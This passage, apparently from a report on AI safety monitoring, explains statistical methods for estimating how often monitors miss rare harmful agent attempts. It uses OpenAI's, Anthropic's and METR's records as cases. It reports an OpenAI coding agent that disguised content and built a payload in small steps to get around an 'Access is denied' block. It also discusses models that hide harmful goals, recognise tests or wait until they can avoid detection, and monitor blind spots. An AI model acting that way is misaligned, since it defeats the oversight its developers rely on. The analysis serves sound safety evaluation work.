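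The experiments show why one response per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, answered only 1.6% of 313 such requests when it gave its most likely response. When it responded to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the estimates from repeated sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

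Angell and colleagues had just 10,000 direct samples per request to check their method against, which give only a rough estimate of a probability near one in 10,000. They also used an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful, and they warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful output that such a judge would miss.

A precise estimate for one request can also be a poor guide to similar requests. Another model reworded one question to Microsoft's Phi-4 in 25 ways, none designed as an attack. The most dangerous rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

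Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities by changing the model's weights to build the proposal. They didn't need examples of the event to start with. They chose a related quantity that they could increase step by step, such as the probability of a particular word, and penalized the proposal for moving too far from the original model.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were appearances of a chosen token in a short text, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The researchers could calculate these probabilities accurately from the model's own token probabilities and use them to check the method's estimates. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by direct sampling would have taken about 100 billion runs.

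For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, importance sampling used less than 1/800 of the compute that direct sampling would need for the same accuracy, even counting the compute used to train the proposal distribution. With 128 runs after training, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value, which is rough but easily accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

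### Routes that the proposal overlooks

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose the developer in the database example thinks only of the delete command. The new proposal types the command in 50% of runs but runs the deleting script only once in 10 million. The weights become

command: 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002

script: 0.000009 / 0.0000001 = 90

In 9,999 out of 10,000 tests with 1,000 runs each, the script never appears. The estimate is then about one in a million, a tenth of the true probability. In the remaining test, a single script run raises the estimate to about 9%, which is 9,000 times too high. The 10,000 estimates still average to the true probability, but a developer normally runs only one test.

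Yang and colleagues give a formula for the spread that separates the two ways a proposal can be poor. Let *r* be the share of the proposal's runs that contain the event, and *n* the number of runs. Let *D* measure how much the mix of routes to the event differs between the proposal and the original model, with zero meaning that the two mixes are the same. Then

(standard deviation / true probability)² = (1 − *r* + *D*) / (*nr*)

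In the first example, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is zero, so with 1,000 runs the standard deviation is about 3% of the true probability. In the second, *r* is still about 0.5, but *D* is about 4 million, so the standard deviation is 90 times the true probability.

The developer would have no warning, because all of the roughly 500 weights in a typical test would be 0.000002, since they all come from the same route. Yang and colleagues likewise write that the diagnostics in their own method "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

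A proposal can therefore have the same blind spots as its designer. If nobody thought of the script when writing the monitor, they may not think of it when building the proposal either. The estimate would then be too low for the same reason that the monitor misses the attempt.

### Splitting

Splitting avoids this problem by sampling every token from the original model. It gets more information from the same number of runs by using more of them on responses that seem to be heading towards the event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted a version of the method from physics.

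Suppose a developer starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them partway through. Ten look as if they may turn toxic and 990 don't. The developer then continues 500 copies drawn from the ten and 500 drawn from the 990, but keeps each group's total weight the same. The suspicious group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its 500 copies has a weight of 0.00002.

If five of the suspicious copies end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. Finishing the ten original suspicious responses without copying them would have produced a toxic one only about a tenth of the time. Liu and colleagues repeat this regrouping several times as the model writes.

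The estimate is correct on average however the developer forms the groups, but how much it varies depends on how good the early signal is. In the main experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. When Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished stories at random, 91% of the estimates were zero. Grouping them only by the toxicity score of the text so far was less efficient than direct sampling. Using the model's internal activity early on and the toxicity score later worked best, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

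Even the best of several signals gave only a twofold gain. The reference value is also uncertain, because the published probability corresponds to only about 13 toxic stories in roughly a million samples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the early signal matters than that splitting greatly extends what a developer can measure.

A more useful advantage of splitting is that its estimates can stay accurate when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, so that more of them counted as toxic. The splitting estimates stayed close to the true values, while those from two methods that used proposals fell up to about 60% below them, because the proposals had concentrated on the original event and seldom produced the newly included stories.

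*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a very small model choose a given token. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out this problem in *Low probability estimation in language models*. Splitting divides the path to the event into levels. If 10% of the cases at each level reach the next, the chance of passing nine levels is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

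Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling over inputs often estimated the event's probability as zero because it never found an input that triggered the event. Another method, which recombined parts of the model's internal activity, tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu argue that the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. A developer deciding whether a monitor is safe enough may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

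### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) combine a proposal distribution with extrapolation. They take a model before and after training that makes a failure rarer, and use the difference between the two versions to make the failure common.

In the main example, a model has to write a program that compares two secret codes. An ordinary comparison can leak information through the time it takes, so the model should use a function designed to prevent this. Before and after training, the model usually doesn't fail even once in 2,000 runs, so a test of that size can't show whether the training helped.

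The method first makes the failure more common. For each possible next token, it compares the probabilities from the trained and untrained versions of the model. It then reverses the change that training made and continues in the same direction, past the untrained version's probabilities, until failures are frequent.

The second step is to choose an amplification strength. Too little amplification produces too few failures, while too much makes nearly every response fail, so the trend levels off. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable strength by measuring how far the amplified model has moved from the original, which doesn't require anyone to label the responses.

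The third step is to estimate the failure rate by generating 1,024 responses at the chosen strength and counting the failures. The method also calculates how quickly the log-probability of each failed response would change if the strength changed slightly. The average of these values over all the failures is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. One batch therefore gives both the failure rate at that strength and the slope, which the developer can use to extrapolate in a straight line back to the original model. The earlier method in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) needed several labeled batches to find the same slope.

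Suppose 10% of responses fail at four steps of amplification beyond the untrained version, and the slope implies that the rate falls tenfold with each step back. The untrained version's estimated failure rate is then 0.1 / 10⁴, or one in 100,000. If the rate really falls eightfold per step, the true value is about one in 41,000. The error in the estimate grows with every step, whether it comes from a modest error in the slope or from a line that isn't quite straight.

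Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The rarest failures had a probability of a few in 100,000. These are strong results for about 1,000 labeled responses per batch, although all the targets were short pieces of code written by one model, Qwen3-8B.

The same experiments contain real examples of overlooked routes. The researchers also reweighted each amplified batch by importance sampling to compare that method with extrapolation. On one coding task, the amplified model's failures included none of the failing programs that the target model wrote. Reweighting gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while extrapolation gave one 31% too high.

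On another task with little overlap, however, the extrapolated estimate was about eight times too low. Extrapolation can give a good estimate even when the amplified batch doesn't include every form of failure, as long as all forms become rarer at a similar rate, but nothing in the batch shows whether they do.

### From model failures to monitor misses

In monitoring, the event to estimate is an attempt that the monitor misses. With full coverage, its probability is *a* × *m* per episode. The formulas for single-miss and cumulative failures use only this product, so a developer that could estimate it directly wouldn't have to know *a* and *m* separately.

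In the earlier example, with one attempt per million episodes and a 10% miss rate, the probability that an episode contains a missed attempt is one in 10 million. Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of events that rare on small models. Angell, Liu and Reichherzer and their colleagues could check their estimates against direct counts only for events at least 100 times more common.

The next table shows which parts of the methods would carry over.

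| Method | What would carry over | What a developer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | The line fit, with each attempt's chance of passing the monitor in place of the elicitation probability | Every important kind of attempt in the test |
| Importance sampling | The reweighting formula, which holds for any yes-or-no event | A proposal that covers all the main routes past the monitor |
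| Splitting | Estimates that are correct on average for any event | An early sign that an episode will become a missed attempt |
| ALE | The point and slope from one batch | Two models whose difference makes missed attempts common |

Extreme-value forecasting is the easiest to apply, because a developer can use a fixed set of transcripts of known attempts. If the monitor reasons in writing before each verdict, it can reach different verdicts on the same transcript, so the developer can run it many times on each transcript and measure how often the transcript passes. The developer could then use a test with 1,000 attempts to forecast results for the 10,000 that agents make in a year in the strictest earlier example. This tenfold extrapolation is well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

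Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis would also apply, including its finding that if the test contains no example of the monitor's blind spot, the forecast will be too low, no matter how precisely the developer measures the other attempts.

The other methods generate new episodes, so something other than the monitor has to judge which ones are harmful. If the monitor did it, an episode would have to be both flagged and passed to count as a miss, and the estimate would always be zero. A similar language model would be a better judge, but the estimate would still be too low if the model overlooked some of the same attempts as the monitor. If it failed to recognize half of the missed attempts, the estimate would be half the true value.

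Wrongly labeling harmless episodes as harmful causes a larger error. Suppose one episode in 10 million is a harmful attempt that the monitor misses, and the judge wrongly labels one harmless episode in 10,000 as harmful. The monitor passes nearly all harmless episodes, so the estimated rate of missed attempts would be about one in 10,000, a thousand times too high. A proposal that favors episodes the judge labels harmful and the monitor passes would probably also sample many of the judge's mistakes.

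The best labels come from checking what happened. Reichherzer and colleagues used programs that inspect or run the code their model writes. For an agent, a program could check whether a protected file still exists or whether a planted password has left the test environment. Such checks work for harm with a definite result, but not for something like subtly misleading research advice.

An event is also harder to amplify when it requires two things to happen. Yang and colleagues tested their method on texts that had to contain one chosen word and on texts that had to contain three, in any order. With training included, the method used less computing than direct sampling for only one of the five three-word events, where it used about one-eleventh as much. A missed attempt may be even harder to amplify, because making an agent more harmful will often make it easier for the monitor to detect.

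Long responses are another obstacle to importance sampling. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences multiply. If every ratio were 1% too high, the weight would be 1.6 times too high after 50 tokens, the longest texts that Yang and colleagues used. After 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, it would be more than 10⁴³ times too high. Real errors would partly cancel, but long episodes still need a proposal that stays extremely close to the original model except at a few decisive steps.

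Developers update their monitors often, and splitting may handle these updates better. An after-the-fact monitor doesn't affect what the agent does, so a developer could run a new version on stored episodes from an earlier splitting test and recalculate the estimate. Episodes from a proposal designed to get past the old monitor would be a poor sample of what gets past the new one. A blocking monitor would require new episodes with either method, because a different verdict changes what the agent does next.

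Even with a perfect estimate for each task tested, a developer could miss rare inputs. Suppose the agent makes a missed attempt 10% of the time on one task in 100,000, and never on any other task. Across the deployment, one episode in a million is then a missed attempt. A developer who measured the probability perfectly on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would have a 99% chance of finding that it was zero for all of them.

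Angell and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using importance sampling to estimate the risk of each request, then using those estimates to predict the highest risks among requests they had held back. The predictions were accurate, but both sets consisted of rewordings of the same 309 requests. Predicting risk across rewordings is much easier than predicting what an agent will do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

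None of these rare-event methods gives an upper confidence bound like the one from the rule of three. Given representative test cases, that bound holds whatever the monitor's weaknesses are. A rare-event estimate needs further assumptions about whether a straight-line trend continues or which routes lead to the event, and a developer can check those assumptions only where failures are common enough to count.

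### An experiment on monitor misses

A useful first experiment would study missed attempts that are rare but still common enough to count. A team could give a small open-weight agent short file-management tasks in an isolated environment, with a hidden list of the files it may delete. After each episode, a program would compare the deleted files with the list. A miss would be any episode in which the agent deleted a file that wasn't on the list and the monitor raised no flag.

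The team could adjust the tasks until about one episode in 10,000 was a miss. A million ordinary episodes would then contain about 100 misses, enough to measure the true rate to within about 20%. A second team, without seeing those results, would estimate the same rate from a few thousand episodes by importance sampling, splitting or amplification. Repeating this for many monitors and sets of tasks would show how often the estimates are too low and by how much.

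The isolation matters because these methods deliberately make failures common. Schwarzer and Niekum give this as a reason to prefer extrapolation when the failures are severe.

The experiment should also estimate the attempt rate, because the miss rate is the joint probability divided by the attempt rate. This calculation needs more accurate estimates than current methods provide. If the true miss rate is 10% and each of the two estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the calculated miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Using the same episodes for both estimates might cancel some of the error.

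The most important test would include a route to the harm that the second team, which builds the proposal, doesn't know about. For example, the agent could also destroy a protected file by saving another file over it. The checking program would count this as a deletion, but the second team would hear only about delete commands. If most misses in the ordinary episodes came from overwritten files and the estimates left them out, a low estimate from the same method would give little reassurance about a real monitor.

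## What a clean operating record shows

Developers gather evidence about their monitors just by running their agents. If a monitor has reviewed millions of episodes without finding a serious attempt, such attempts may be very rare. But the monitor may also be unable to recognize them, since a monitor that never flagged anything would leave an equally clean record.

### OpenAI's first five months

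In March 2026, OpenAI described such a record for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), its monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories over five months. A trajectory is the full record of one session, which corresponds to an episode. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and the results of its commands. It assigns each suspicious case a category and severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end, and people then investigate.

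About 1,000 sessions received a moderate-severity alert, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (roughly, a model's sustained pursuit of a hidden goal).

OpenAI described an agent that ran into an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that its own prompt had encouraged this and rewrote the prompt, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The monitor caught this agent, but the record would not include one that hid the same behavior well enough to avoid detection.

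Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's view, mostly in custom or local setups. That is excellent coverage, but it could still leave out nearly 20,000 episodes in a record of 20 million. The larger gap is that OpenAI, by its own account, could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

### What zero detections rule out

If a monitor reads every episode, a randomly chosen episode is a *caught* attempt with probability *a*(1 − *m*). By the rule of three, *N* independent episodes without a catch give a 95% upper confidence bound of about

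*a*(1 − *m*) ≤ 3/*N*

Taking 20 million as a low reading of "tens of millions", the bound is one caught attempt in 6.7 million episodes. But a developer worries about the attempts that the monitor missed, and their expected number is *Nam*. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by *Nm*/(1 − *m*) gives

expected misses = *Nam* ≤ 3*m*/(1 − *m*)

The number of episodes has dropped out, and only the miss rate is left.

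| Miss rate | Most attempts compatible with the record | Most misses compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.03 | 0.03 |
| 17% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 |
| 99% | 300 | 297 |

The figures are expected numbers over the whole record. A clean record means there were probably no misses if the monitor is good, but if it misses 99% of serious attempts, nearly 300 could have passed in the same five months. Nobody can tell from the record alone which row applies, so the miss rate has to be estimated from other evidence.

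A longer record lowers the highest possible miss rate per episode, which improves the forecast for a fixed number of future episodes. It doesn't lower the numbers in the table, because they are counts of misses during the record itself. If the next period contains ten times as many episodes as the record, the highest expected number of misses is also ten times as high.

The miss rate here must be the rate for the most severe attempts. If the monitor detects a serious attempt but grades it as moderate, that counts as a miss unless a reviewer corrects the grade. A developer can't use Anthropic's measured miss rate of 17% for overeager actions, because those are mostly less serious and easier to explain away.

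The bound is weaker still if attempts come in bursts. Suppose they come in groups of 700, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and the monitor would notice any group. A record with no such group rules out more than about three of them over the period, but three groups would contain 2,100 attempts.

That attack came less than four months after OpenAI published its record. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses it alongside wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. The attack doesn't contradict the March figures, which covered ordinary coding sessions and not security tests without the usual product safeguards. Anyone who took the March record as evidence about OpenAI's agents in general would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

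### Auditing the episodes that passed

The most direct way to find misses is to look for them. The developer draws *n* episodes at random from those that the monitor passed, and careful reviewers read them. If the reviewers find *x* attempts, then

estimated misses = passed episodes × *x*/*n*

estimated miss rate = estimated misses / (estimated misses + caught attempts)

In the invented example at the start, the monitor caught 90 attempts and passed 98,911 episodes, ten of which were missed attempts. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the passed episodes would find one miss on average. If they find one, they would estimate 9.9 misses in total and a miss rate of 9.9%, close to the true rate of 10%. But they have about a 34% chance of finding none, which would make the estimated miss rate zero. If they find two, the estimate is 18%.

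That example assumed one attempt per thousand episodes. When attempts are much rarer, reviewers have to read far more episodes. The next table uses the developer that runs ten million episodes a day and finds nine genuine attempts among the flags. It shows how many passed episodes the developer's reviewers would have to read, without finding a miss, to rule out various miss rates.

| Miss rate to rule out | Misses a day at that rate | Passed episodes to read |
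|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 370,000 |
| 50% | 9 | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 1 | 30 million |

Reading 370,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than 30 years, and would show only that the monitor catches at least a tenth of attempts. Ruling out a 10% miss rate would require reading every transcript the monitor passed over a three-day period.

A developer can save effort by reading more of the episodes with high suspicion scores. Suppose reviewers read one in 100 of the 100,000 passed episodes closest to the threshold and one in 10,000 of the other 9.9 million, or about 2,000 transcripts a day. To keep the estimate correct on average, each miss they find near the threshold counts as 100 and each miss elsewhere as 10,000.

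Sampling high-scoring episodes more heavily works well for near misses. But in a blind spot, the monitor gives harmful episodes low scores, so they are rarely sampled. The estimate would omit them on most days, then jump by 10,000 when a reviewer found one. A single overlooked route can distort an importance sampling estimate in much the same way.

Reviewers also miss some attempts. If they recognize only 70% of the attempts they read, the developer should divide its estimate of the monitor's misses by 0.7, but it has to test the reviewers to learn that rate. An AI reviewer could read 30 million transcripts, but it might overlook the same attempts as the monitor.

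Audits are still worth doing because they sample the attempts agents actually make, including kinds nobody had thought of. They are most useful for common misbehavior. If attempts are as rare as one in a million, an audit of practical size will nearly always find none.

### Planting test cases

The developer can get around this rarity by adding synthetic attacks to the live traffic, the same method that keeps reviewers alert. The estimate is simply

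estimated miss rate = planted cases missed / planted cases

If the developer plants 300 cases and the monitor misses 30, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 14%. If the monitor catches nine real attempts a day, it would then be missing about one a day, or between 0.7 and 1.5 using the ends of the interval.

Planted cases make a clean record much more valuable. If the monitor catches all 299 planted cases, that rules out a miss rate above 1%. Together with a record of no real detections, this limits the expected number of misses to about 0.03. The developer can have at least 90% confidence in that limit, because each of the two bounds behind it has a 5% chance of being wrong.

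OpenAI already has some of the data for this calculation. Many of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from attacks by its own staff, which are effectively planted cases. The company did not publish exactly how many alerts came from these attacks or how many attacks there were. If there were 500 such alerts, the monitor would have caught every one of 500 attacks but only half of 1,000.

OpenAI reported one test with a known outcome, in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. IT Brief UK reports that the latest monitor performed perfectly, and that OpenAI considers the test easier than real use in several respects.

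Miss rates measured on planted cases can be too low if real attempts are subtler. In the example with nine catches a day, a 10% miss rate on planted cases suggests one missed attempt a day. If the monitor misses 90% of real attempts, it misses 81 a day. Planting more cases would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting it. A developer can make the cases more realistic by copying incidents that staff discovered by accident, but those incidents may have been easier to notice than the ones nobody found.

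Planting test cases is also harder with a blocking monitor. An after-the-fact monitor only needs a finished transcript, so staff can insert a synthetic one. To test a blocking monitor in live use, they have to replace an agent's command just before it runs and make sure the replacement does no harm if the monitor lets it through.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly equals the share of the population caught the first time. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the number of attempts if a developer has two ways of detecting them.

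Suppose the monitor catches *n*ₐ attempts, employees report *n*ᵦ, and *n*ₐᵦ attempts are on both lists. Then

estimated total = *n*ₐ × *n*ᵦ / *n*ₐᵦ

estimated miss rate of the monitor = 1 − *n*ₐᵦ/*n*ᵦ

If the monitor catches 90 attempts, employees report 20, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 and the monitor's miss rate is 10%. The two lists contain 92 different attempts, so about eight escaped both.

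The calculation uses real attempts and doesn't require knowing in advance how common they are. But it assumes that employees are as likely to report an attempt the monitor missed as one it caught. If employees and the monitor both tend to notice the obvious attempts, the estimates of the total number of attempts and of the monitor's miss rate will be too low.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how large this error can be, because the true total is known. The testers blocked 143 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, and both blocked 137. From those counts, capture–recapture estimates a total of 978 dangerous commands, when there were 1,053. It also estimates that 35 commands got past both, when 110 did, and that the classifier missed 4.2% of the commands, when it missed 11.0%. The testers' and classifier's catches overlapped only a little more than independent catches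 would have, but that was enough to make the estimate leave out two-thirds of the commands that both missed.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees reported, so the capture–recapture formula gives an estimated miss rate of zero. The reliability of that estimate depends on the number of reports, which OpenAI did not publish.

| Employee reports, all flagged by the monitor | Upper bound on the miss rate |
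|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

These bounds apply only to the kind of behavior that employees notice. Suppose half of all attempts are obvious and half are subtle, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If employees report a tenth of the obvious attempts, the monitor will have flagged everything they reported, as OpenAI says its monitor did, while missing 50% of all attempts. The perfect overlap also can't show how well the monitor detects scheming, since the employees' reports evidently included no case at the highest level.

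The second list should come from a source with different weaknesses, such as network logs or a program that checks whether protected files have changed. If that source tends to catch what the monitor misses, capture–recapture will overestimate the miss rate, which is safer than underestimating it. With three sources, the developer can also check whether some pairs overlap more than independent sources would, although it still can't count the attempts missing from all three lists.

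### The older argument about very low failure rates

Engineers faced a similar problem when software took over critical functions in aircraft. A common target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that ordinary testing could not establish such a low rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. They also considered models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and concluded that these would need far too much testing as well.

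A large AI deployment that runs ten million episodes a day completes three billion in 300 days. That would be enough to certify a failure rate of one in a billion per episode, if the developer left the model and the monitor unchanged and could tell when a failure had occurred. The second condition is harder to meet because a missed attempt is by definition one that the monitor did not report, whereas investigators can hardly overlook a crashed aircraft.

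Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what somebody should expect from a system that has run without failure so far. Suppose that before seeing the record, an observer considers every failure rate *p* equally plausible. The chance of *t* clean episodes is about exp(−*pt*), so the record makes low rates more plausible than high ones. Averaging the chance of *s* further clean episodes over all rates, with these new weights, gives

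P(next *s* are clean) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for some period without failure, such as a year, has about even odds of running for another period of the same length without failure.

| Length of the next period, compared with the record | Chance that it is also clean |
|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 99% |
| One-tenth | 91% |
| The same | 50% |
| Five times | 17% |
| Ten times | 9% |

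For OpenAI's record, the formula gives a 50% chance that the same number of new episodes would produce no highest-severity alerts. The "five times" row matters because the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. If OpenAI's internal use grew at a similar pace, the next five months could contain five times as many episodes as the record, and the chance of no highest-severity alerts would be 17%.

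To be 99% sure of getting through 10 billion episodes without a failure, a developer relying on this formula would need a clean record of 990 billion episodes. An observer who starts out more optimistic will get better odds, but part of that confidence comes from the initial optimism rather than the record.

Chance alone can also produce a clean record. A company that should expect one serious incident a year has a 37% chance of a year without any. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

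### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most developers start with some idea of how reliable their system is, but few can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a compromise now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only the beliefs it can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic result that any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

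*Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) covers the case where the only belief a developer can defend is a probability θ that the system has no relevant fault. For an AI model, θ might be the probability that it has no tendency at all towards some kind of sabotage. The developer makes no claim about how often the model would fail if it did have the tendency.

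Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would get through the whole record without failing. It would then get through the record and an equally long second period with probability *x*², so

P(second period is clean, given a clean record) = [θ + (1 − θ)*x*²] / [θ + (1 − θ)*x*]

The pessimist chooses the *x* that minimizes the chance of a second clean period. If θ is 50%, that *x* is about 0.41, which makes the chance 83% and means the system fails on average 0.9 times per period. A system that failed much more often would almost certainly have failed in the first period, and one that failed much less often would be unlikely to fail in the next.

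| Prior probability of no fault | Worst-case chance of a second clean period |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

A modest belief that the system is sound, if somebody can justify it, therefore gives considerably better than even odds. That belief has to rest on evidence other than the operating record, such as how the developer trained the model, or the developer would count the record twice.

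The calculation also assumes that the monitor would notice any failure. Suppose instead that it can miss some, and that there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, which would lead to ten attempts during the record. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it catches none of these attempts is about exp(−10(1 − *m*)). The next table uses Bayes' rule to give the probability that the model has the tendency despite a clean record.

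| Monitor and model | Chance of the tendency after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 17% miss rate | 0.003% |
| 90% miss rate | 3.9% |
| 99% miss rate | 9.1% |
| Any miss rate, but the model makes no attempts yet | 10% |

A clean record almost rules out the tendency if the monitor is good, but hardly changes its probability if the monitor is very poor. Shared blind spots also limit what the record shows. If all ten attempts are of one kind, and there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect that kind at all, a clean record still leaves a 1.1% chance of the tendency. No number of further attempts of the same kind would lower that chance.

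### A long record with visible failures

Self-driving cars illustrate how much a long record can show when failures are easy to see. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

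Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a long record on public roads, and its published safety data show far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Injury crashes are common enough for this record to be strong evidence about their rate.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the human rate even 275 million miles would lead to only about three deaths. A good average also doesn't show how the cars behave in unusual conditions.

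AI developers can collect far more episodes than Waymo can collect miles, but they have nothing as reliable as a crash report. The nearest equivalent is harm that outsiders would notice. The absence of major incidents in a public deployment is fairly good evidence against frequent, conspicuous harm, however much the monitor misses, because customers and victims can notice such harm themselves, but it is little evidence against a weakness hidden in a program and not yet exploited.

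### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR used this kind of record in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

The record helped make up for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment tests. METR thought these tests might be less sensitive than they seemed, because the model might recognize that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. A clean record over a few weeks of public use mainly makes it less likely that the tests missed something dramatic and common, and can't show that minor misaligned behavior is absent.

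By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In METR's review of that assessment, published in October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they were much less satisfied with the evidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

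METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. An assessment that would probably have reached the same result in a more dangerous world is weak evidence of safety, and a clean operating record has the same problem. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version gave METR the impression that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

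Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the text, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during the publication process.

### When weak or well-behaved models carry the assurance

METR judged that the risk was low and that monitoring provided poor evidence, and these judgments are consistent. Risk can be low without a good monitor if models seldom attempt serious harm, or if their attempts would fail anyway. Suppose a monitor misses 90% of serious attempts, so that a clean record is compatible with up to 27 misses. If one missed attempt in a thousand would lead to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 0.027.

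Limited capability can also make the record itself more informative. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, argues roughly as follows:

1. Earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were not good enough at hiding to conceal consistent harmful goals across a great deal of use.
2. If they had had such goals, people would therefore have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any after those models' release.
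4. The way Anthropic develops its models therefore tends to produce models without such goals, and Mythos Preview is probably no exception.

The first step gives a reason, independent of the record, to think that the miss rate for this kind of behavior was low. Without it, that evidence would have to come from planted cases. The argument is good for models that are clumsy at concealment, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic gave it less weight than before because capabilities improved more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases.

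A more capable model might decide that it can't risk getting caught, and either do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Its record would also be clean, as in the last row of the Bayesian table. Anthropic considers this behavior very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because such a strategy would probably not appear fully formed and earlier failures would have revealed it. That is plausible if capabilities rise gradually, but if they jump, the first model with a motive to hide might already be able to do so.

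Some of the evidence comes from outside the operating record. Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models, but small changes to its normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. The company notes that it used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, so the result may not carry over to much more capable models. It also drew some reassurance from limited work on recent models' internal activity, which might reveal a model that behaves well only to avoid detection more easily than its actions would.

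In its August report, Anthropic relies more on its assessment of its models than on its safeguards. It considers it unlikely that the models have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely that they have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists as a limitation that the models may be better at covert behavior than Anthropic believes.

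METR's June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) gives some direct support for the claim about capabilities. METR explained that Anthropic's monitors would almost immediately have caught the employee who attacked them if the monitors had also read that person's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to fool or disable the monitors. This protection depends on models continuing to plan in text that a monitor reads.

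Relying on a model's good alignment requires evidence about whether it attempts bad behavior in the conditions that matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats monitoring during training and use as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and audits in which someone actively tries to bring out bad behavior. A model can look very safe on average across ordinary sessions and still misbehave often in a particular situation.

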